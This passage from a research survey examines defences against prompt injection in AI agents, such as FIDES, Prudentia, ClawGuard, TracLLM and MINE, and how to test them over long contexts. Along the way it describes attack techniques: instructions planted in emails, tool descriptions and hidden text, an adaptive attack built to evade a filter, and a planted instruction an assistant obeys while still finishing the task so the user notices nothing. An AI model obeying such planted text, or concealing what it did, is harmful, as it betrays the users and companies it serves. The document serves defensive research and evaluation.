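An instruction in an email can't change the recipient, because the planner never reads it.

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) has a planner that writes its plan as code. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), that plan cannot depend on what the tools return. CaMeL therefore suits the three-step summary but not a request to do whatever is on today's to-do list, because the planner has to read the list to know which tools to use. FIDES is more flexible because its planner can open a variable and accept the untrusted label, or ask the second model a question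 with only a few permitted answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a company can decide to trust it. The attacker may still cause the wrong answer, so a company should not decide whether to pay based on an answer drawn from an outsider's email.

Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard restricts actions without labels. Before any tool runs, a model derives rules from the user's request and the user confirms them. The software then allows, blocks or asks about each tool call according to lists of permitted and forbidden commands, files and network addresses. With these checks, the agents withstood every attack in their three benchmarks of web and local content, and 87% of attacks through skill files, up from 57%. The rules limit which resources an agent can reach more than what it sends to them, so a false account number in a permitted payment form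 could still pass.

### What the restrictions cost

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When the policy checks were off, some attacks succeeded on every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so the checks rather than the hidden variables provide the guarantee. Hiding and revealing variables reduced completed tasks by only 6.3% without the checks. The checks reduced completed tasks further, and Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for such systems at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

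They argue that the comparison behind this figure is unfair because it counts a task as failed if the protected agent needs human approval, but lets the unprotected agent act without approval. In practice, they say, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before consequential actions. They therefore count the tasks that each agent completes with at most $k$ approvals, written TCR@$k$. At $k = 0$, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an ordinary agent that must ask before each consequential action completed 24% of tasks, and FIDES completed 50%. Prudentia, a new system that extends FIDES with a planner that takes the security rules into account, completed 59%.

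Labels thus save work for a company that already requires approvals, but they make an agent that could otherwise act freely complete fewer tasks. The comparison also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. On WASP, a test in which agents comment or vote on web pages, ordinary agents were diverted in 15 to 61% of cases. Prudentia was never diverted, never needed approval, and completed at least as many tasks, but none of those tasks required the planner to read what strangers had written.

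Asking the user for approval can also let an attack through. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole email, which the software then treats as trusted. If the email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. If it also contains an instruction that the user doesn't notice, perhaps in invisible text, the endorsement covers that too. The zero attack rate on AgentDojo rests on the assumption that users review each request properly and reject the bad ones. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to approve without reading, and they leave the design of better approval screens to future work.

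The guarantees also assume that the labels are right and that the user, the tools and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. They therefore do not cover a malicious tool description, or a file that another agent's software presents as a user message. Limited leaks are also possible, because an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about the confidential data that led to those calls.

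### Harm that involves no forbidden action

In the three-step summary, the planner followed the security policy and sent the message to the right person. But the second model read the emails, and a sentence planted in them could have made the summary false. FIDES would still deliver it, because by default the software checks tool calls but not replies to the user, which Costa and colleagues treat as inconsequential.

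All four jobs in LongPIBench fall into this gap. An assistant that gives a bad paper a high score or shortlists a weak candidate opens no forbidden file and contacts no stranger. Its output is the kind the user requested, and the harm comes when a person relies on it.

Costa and colleagues note that developers can extend the checks to replies, but a strict rule would block every summary of outside email. Showing the label to the reader would be more practical. The purchasing manager could see that a recommendation is based on a bidder's own brochure, though she could not tell from the label whether the brochure was honest.

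If an answer looks suspicious, context traceback can help find its cause. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the $K$ passages that contributed most to a given output. It divides the context into $2K$ groups, measures how much each group raises the probability of that output, and keeps the $K$ groups that raise it most. It then splits each of these in half and repeats the process until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, it starts with ten groups of 20 and discards half the context in the first round.

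The researchers tested this on documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, with a malicious instruction inserted five times. Of the passages the program picked, 94 to 98% contained planted text, and it found 77 to 84% of all the passages containing planted text. Removing the five passages it ranked highest cut the attacks' success rate from 77 to 96% down to at most 3%. Asking the model to cite its own sources worked much worse, partly because planted text can include an instruction not to cite it.

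Traceback took 6 to 11 minutes per document on a server with four high-end graphics processors, so it is too slow to check every answer. It also starts only after somebody notices that an answer is wrong, and a moderately inflated review might never arouse suspicion. When traceback finds the document responsible, the company can remove it before it misleads anyone else.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

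The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never be fully removed. Designers of information-flow systems, however, claim guarantees against it. Kolluri and colleagues write that their approach provably eliminates such attacks if the labels and policies are correct.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use "injection" to mean different things. The NCSC's doubt is about the model, and the evidence supports it. Models still infer authority partly from style, and training that teaches a model to resist injections in an abstract can fail on a full paper. The designers accept that planted text may still mislead the model, and guarantee only that the system won't take certain actions without approval. That guarantee can protect a company's payments while its assistant still writes biased summaries.

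Researchers still disagree about how much useful work an agent can do under the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues call CaMeL incompatible with agents that choose their tools as they go. FIDES and Prudentia reduce the problem, but o3-mini still left 41% of AgentDojo's tasks unfinished under Prudentia when nobody was available to approve an action. Some of those failures may reflect the model's ability rather than the policy, and better planners may reduce them. A task such as following a supplier's onboarding instructions is harder, because the user wants the agent to act on an outsider's words. A label can only show that someone has to decide how far to trust those words.

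## How to measure safety over the full context

Before testers can score anything, they have to decide whose instructions the assistant should have followed. Emailing the price comparison to an outside address is correct if the employee asked the purchasing assistant to do it, but a leak if the instruction came from a supplier's product sheet.

### The unit of test

Most safety tests consist of a prompt and a rule for scoring the answer. For an assistant that reads files and email, the unit of test should be a whole context in which the tester knows where every part came from:

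$$c = \big[(x_1, k_1, a_1), \dots, (x_n, k_n, a_n)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a piece of text, $k_i$ is the channel it arrived through, and $a_i$ is its author. The test case also needs the user's task, what the user has authorised, the tools and their permissions, the attacker's goal, and a check for each outcome.

The tester should save the context that the model received, which may differ from the one the tester prepared. Santos-Grueiro's replays showed that software can remove a rule before the model sees it, and a tester who had saved only the original conversation would blame the model for breaking it. A tester can also overstate the model's resistance by counting a run as a success when the agent never called the tool whose output contained the attack, so the model never received it.

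### What a test has to vary

Earlier results disagree partly because each study held constant a factor that another varied. A full test would vary the channel, the position of the planted text, the length of the context, the number of turns, whether the context is compacted, the attacker's goal, and how closely that goal resembles the user's task.

The channel that carries an attack can change which model looks safest. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed the same malicious text in either a tool's output or its description, keeping the task, the tools and the check for success the same. They tested 13 models in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for such experiments. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's task in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and in 74.6% when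 it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the channel changed. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so the ranking for one channel barely predicted the ranking for the other. Some of these reversals may involve models that were nearly tied. For the median model, the worse of the two channels was only 1.4 points worse than tool outputs, so testing tool outputs alone would be about right for many models and badly wrong for a few. A small pilot can help find those few. When Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four environments to predict each model's weaker channel in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time.

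There is less evidence on how much it matters whether the injected goal resembles the user's, because most tests keep the resemblance roughly constant. Dziemian and colleagues always chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing, and left less related actions to future work. In the purchasing example, a tester could vary the resemblance by planting a request in the product sheet for the assistant to rank this supplier first, copy the comparison to an outside address, or delete a calendar entry. These requests range from almost part of the user's task to unrelated to it.

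The effects of length and position are hard to separate. Harmless text added after a planted line moves the line further from the end of the context, and text added before it moves it further from the system prompt. A tester can't lengthen the context and keep both distances the same, so they need to test several positions at each length.

Testing every combination is impractical. Five channels, three positions, four lengths, three numbers of turns, compaction on or off, three goals and two degrees of resemblance make 2,160 combinations, or 648,000 runs per model at 300 trials each. It is more practical to start from one realistic context, vary one factor at a time, and then test together the factors that might affect each other. Length and the presence of an attack are the obvious first pair.

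### Four conditions

To find out whether length makes an attack more dangerous, a test needs short and long versions of each context, both clean and attacked. Let $F$ be the share of runs that fail, with $S$ and $L$ for short and long and $C$ and $A$ for clean and attacked. The extra harm that the attack does in long contexts is

$$\Delta = (F_{LA} - F_{LC}) - (F_{SA} - F_{SC})$$

Suppose a failure means that the purchasing assistant emails the comparison to someone who shouldn't have it. These numbers are invented:

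| | Clean | Attacked | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Long context | 12% | 30% | 18 points |

So $\Delta = 18 - 6 = 12$ points. A tester who ran only the attacked versions would overstate how much length strengthens the attack. They would see failures rise by 20 points, from 10% to 30%, but 8 of those points come from mistakes that the assistant makes in long contexts even without an attack, such as picking the wrong address from a long list.

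The clean conditions can also show that an attack had no effect. In the code-review tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes both when they contained the plainest kind of planted instruction and when they contained none.

A low attack success rate in long contexts may mean only that the model has become less capable. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo checks whether the model can do each of the attacker's tasks by running it alone, as if the user had requested it. If the model can't do the task even then, its failure to do it for an attacker is not evidence of safety. Tests of how context length affects safety should also run this check in the long context.

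The formula can also understate the effect of length, because failure rates can't exceed 100%. If an attack already succeeds 98% of the time in short contexts, $\Delta$ will be close to zero or negative even if length makes the model much easier to mislead. Testers should therefore include attacks of moderate strength, or compare log-odds instead of percentages.

### The same questions in short and long contexts

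In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built a set of matched contexts that comes close to this design. They started with 900 questions from Inj-SQuAD, a benchmark that plants instructions in short encyclopedia passages. For each question, GPT-5.4-mini found the sentence that contained the answer, then expanded the text before and after it into passages of 1,500 to 2,000 words each, without giving the answer away. Of the 900 questions, 694 passed the checks. Their long versions form the new set, LC-Inj-SQuAD, and average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

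The table shows how often three models produced what the attacker wanted, first with the short versions and then with the long ones. Each figure is an average over five styles of attack.

| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the data | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Repeating the question after the data | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
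| MINE | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

Without a defence, context length made little difference. The reminder helped the larger Llama model considerably in short contexts but stopped helping in long ones. Phan and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes such warnings. The other two models gained little or nothing from the reminder in short contexts, so longer contexts could not reduce its benefit much. However, a differently worded warning helped Qwen in both short and long contexts, so extra text does not always dilute warnings.

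The averages also hide opposite effects, so a single score for "long-context robustness" would be close to meaningless here. When the software repeated the question to the larger Llama model, the success rate of a plain planted instruction fell from 16% to 4% as the context grew, while that of an attack that imitated a finished exchange rose from 16% to 33%.

MINE, the researchers' own defence, is a filter that keeps only the sentences most relevant to the question and most similar to one another. Its results look stable across context lengths, but it kept up to 5 pieces of text from the short contexts and up to 40 from the long ones, so the comparison changes both the context length and the limit on how much text the filter keeps.

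The data are almost enough to calculate $\Delta$ for wrong answers. The results for the larger Llama model without a defence are as follows.

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | 7.5% wrong | 60.6% wrong |
| Long context | not reported | 70.1% wrong |

The attack added 53.1 points of wrong answers in short contexts. If $x$ is the missing figure, then

$$\Delta = (70.1 - x) - 53.1 = 17.0 - x$$

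If length alone did no harm, $x$ would be 7.5 and $\Delta$ would be 9.5 points. If the model got 17% of the clean long questions wrong, $\Delta$ would be zero, and length would not have made the attack worse. When the software repeated the question, the model answered 86% of the long questions correctly even under the plainest attack. This indirectly suggests that $x$ is at most about 14 and that $\Delta$ is positive but small. Repeating the question may itself help the model, though, so running the 694 clean long contexts would be much better than guessing.

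The set has other limits. It covers only two context lengths, and its long contexts are about a twelfth as long as the purchasing assistant's. The filler is machine-written, and the planted requests, such as writing an advertisement for shoes, typically have nothing to do with the question.

### Outcomes to report together

Evaluations usually report the attack success rate, but it leaves out most of what a user would want to know. Suppose an employee asks for a comparison formatted according to the company's purchasing guide, and a supplier's product sheet contains a request to copy in an outside address. A tester should record five outcomes.

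| Outcome | What to check |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Did the comparison go to the outside address? |
| Task completion under attack | Did the right colleagues get a correct comparison? |
| Refusal of legitimate delegated instructions | Did the assistant ignore the guide's rule to convert prices to euros? |
| Visibility to the user | Did the final reply mention the extra recipient? |
| Effects in later sessions | Does next week's comparison also go to the outside address? |

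A model can follow a planted instruction and still complete the user's task. In Phan and colleagues' short-context tests, the small Llama model answered 44.8% of questions correctly under the plainest attack and obeyed the planted instruction 79.4% of the time. These rates add up to more than 100%, so it did both in at least 24% of cases. In those cases, a user who checked only the answer to her question would have found nothing wrong.

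A defence can also prevent attacks by stopping the model from doing its task. One trained detector reduced attack success to zero on both the short and the long set, so it would rank first by that measure alone. But when the attack was disguised as a natural turn in a conversation, the larger Llama model with this detector answered only 4% of the short questions and 20% of the long ones.

Runs in which the agent produces malformed output also need to be counted. Phan and colleagues also tested defences on *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools, and reported the attack success rate only among runs with well-formed output. For Qwen3 30B with the task repeated after the data, that rate was 33.6%, but it excluded nearly a quarter of the runs. An agent that produces unusable output has failed the user, even though it hasn't obeyed the attacker.

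To measure whether a model refuses delegated instructions, a test has to include some that the model should follow. The purchasing guide's rule about euros should arrive through the same channel as the attack and have similar wording. Otherwise, a system that deletes every instruction from every file would get a perfect score. A filter like MINE might remove such a rule along with the attack, because a sentence about currencies may not look relevant to a question about suppliers. MINE's tests included no delegated instructions of this kind.

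If an attack adds a recipient to an email, the measure of visibility should record whether the assistant discloses the recipient, says nothing or lies, and whether any disclosure comes before or after the email is sent. Measuring effects in later sessions requires a second session in which the user makes an ordinary request and no new attack arrives. A control group whose first session contained no attack shows how many of the failures would have happened anyway.

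Testers should also publish how often the outcomes occur together. Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of runs and the assistant completes the user's task in 90%. The user will probably notice that something is wrong if the attacks succeed only in runs where the task fails, but probably won't if they succeed only in runs where the assistant completes the task and replies without mentioning the attack.

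### What a low rate means

In the public competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 0.39$$

In practice, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeating the same text in the same scenario often gives the same result. Suppose that 10 out of 100 scenarios can be broken 5% of the time and the other 90 never can. The average rate is still 0.5%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have broken only about 10% of them. An attacker who picks a scenario at random for each attempt still has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The tester therefore needs to specify whether all 100 attempts target the same scenario.

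The difference was large in Gray Swan's results for its stronger attacks on the same model. A single attack worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, but the measured rate was 63%. The independent calculation gives an upper limit, at least on average, for an attacker who doesn't learn from the model's replies. An attacker who does learn can exceed that limit, so a published rate should always come with the number of attempts and what the attacker could see.

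Zero failures also need careful reading. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 300 trials gives

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.01$$

A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so a tester needs about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a rate of up to 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial.

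These limits assume that the trials are independent, but benchmarks reuse material. The original AgentDojo has 629 security cases, which it creates by combining 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals. If each group of $m$ trials shares an attack text and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the trials carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 300 trials consist of 30 attack texts used 10 times each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 55 independent trials, and no failures among them would still allow a rate of about 5%.

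The four-condition design needs even more data, because $\Delta$ combines the random error of four rates. With the invented numbers above and 100 independent runs per condition, the 12-point estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. With 694 runs per condition, the margin falls to about 5 points. Matching the short and long versions of each question usually narrows the margin further, since some questions are easy or hard in every condition.

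Scoring errors can also outnumber unsafe answers when these are rare. In LongSafety, Lu and colleagues used language-model judges that agreed with the correct label 92% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare models that give unsafe answers at least a quarter of the time. But if such a judge were wrong equally often about safe and unsafe answers, a model that gave unsafe answers 1% of the time would appear to give them almost 9% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a successful injection may also mislead the model that judges it. AgentDojo avoids both problems by using ordinary code to check what changed in the simulated workplace, such as whether an email was sent. Code can check actions this way, but it can't tell whether a summary is slanted, so some scoring errors are unavoidable there.

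### Why attack sets age

A fixed set of attacks becomes an easier test over time because developers can train models on it. It can also mislead from the start. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack without being robust, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new attacks, including ones aimed at a specific defence.

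The tests of MINE are a good example because they include an attack designed with full knowledge of the filter. On long contexts, the five fixed styles of attack succeeded 0.4% of the time against the larger Llama model protected by MINE. The attack designed for the filter hid the instruction in text on the same topic as the document, so that it would look relevant, and placed two such passages at opposite ends. It succeeded 23.2% of the time in long contexts and 4.8% in short ones. The model's accuracy on long contexts also fell from 89% to 65%.

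The adaptive attack revealed a weakness in long contexts that the fixed attacks had missed. MINE still had the highest accuracy of the defences tested this way. But the attack was aimed mainly at MINE, so attacks designed against the other defences might do even more damage to them.

Collecting more old attacks doesn't solve the problem. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into PICorpus, which has 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Most entries from public competitions are failed attempts, and in two of the competitions only about 2% of the distinct entries succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis also report that common benchmarks underrepresent the kinds of attack that participants in one competition favoured when they could adapt their attacks.

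Fixed sets are still useful for comparing this month's model with last month's, but showing that a system resists attackers also requires adaptive tests. Testers should report how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker knew about the defence, and whether the attacker could see the model's replies. They should also withhold some attacks from the developers, so that a later test can show whether training on the others produced more general resistance.

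### What current tests leave out

AgentDojo is probably the most complete of the older tests. Its agents have 70 tools for office work, messaging, banking and travel, and some tasks need up to 18 tool calls. It measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Its data can reach 7,000 tokens and its tool descriptions 4,000, so Liu and colleagues are too sweeping when they claim that older benchmarks use at most a few hundred tokens. However, AgentDojo does not vary length systematically.

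InjecAgent is simpler. It gives the model one malicious tool result and checks what the model does next, so it doesn't test whether the agent can plan and finish a task.

PIAtlas, the taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts attacks into six classes by what the attacker manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily the instruction can be read on inspection, the reason to comply, the situation the model believes it is in, or the form of the reply. A tester can use these classes to check that a set of attacks contains more than variations on one trick. The taxonomy deliberately leaves out the channel, the attacker's goal and how the attacker found the text, so it can't show whether a test covers the whole context.

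| Test or taxonomy | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Agents that take several steps, with and without attacks; task completion and attack success | Length as a variable, attacks in tool descriptions, visibility, later sessions |
| InjecAgent | One malicious tool result and the agent's next action | Planning, task completion, length, visibility, later sessions |
| LC-Inj-SQuAD | 694 matched short and long contexts; correct answers and attack success | Results for clean long contexts, tools, conversations, later sessions |
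| PIAtlas | Six ways in which the wording of an attack can work | Channel, goal, search method, the structure of attacks over several turns |
| LongSafety | Risky user requests with and without long documents, placed before or after them | Instructions from third parties, tools, conversations, later sessions |
| LongPIBench | Four document jobs, clean and attacked; position and goal, with length varied in one job | Tools, work in several steps, visibility, later sessions |
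| Public competition | Human attackers; tools, code and screens; harmful actions and concealment | Length as a variable, attacks over several turns, goals unrelated to the task, later sessions |

Sakib and colleagues have filled one gap in AgentDojo by moving the attack to tool descriptions. None of the seven evaluations in the table measures an agent that uses tools over several steps in all four conditions of length and attack. The tests with long documents do not check whether the assistant hides what it did. The competition checked this but did not vary length. None of the seven puts legitimate delegated instructions and malicious ones in the same long document to see whether the model can follow the legitimate ones and ignore the rest.

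The largest gap is that none of the seven follows planted text over time, through compaction or into another session. Dabirsiaghi's tests of compaction and the studies of poisoned memory show that these steps matter, but they mostly examined each step separately. Nobody has measured how often a sentence in a long document gets into a summary, persists into memory and changes an action days later while the user's ordinary work still looks correct.

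The purchasing assistant could be used to test this. In the first session, it would read a purchasing guide it should follow and a short or long set of supplier files, with or without a planted instruction. The software would then compact the history and save its usual notes. In the second session, the employee would ask for a new comparison, with no attacker present. Running each of the four conditions 300 times with the attack in a file and 300 times with it in a tool description would take 2,400 two-session runs per model. The competition collected more than a hundred times as many attempts in three weeks.
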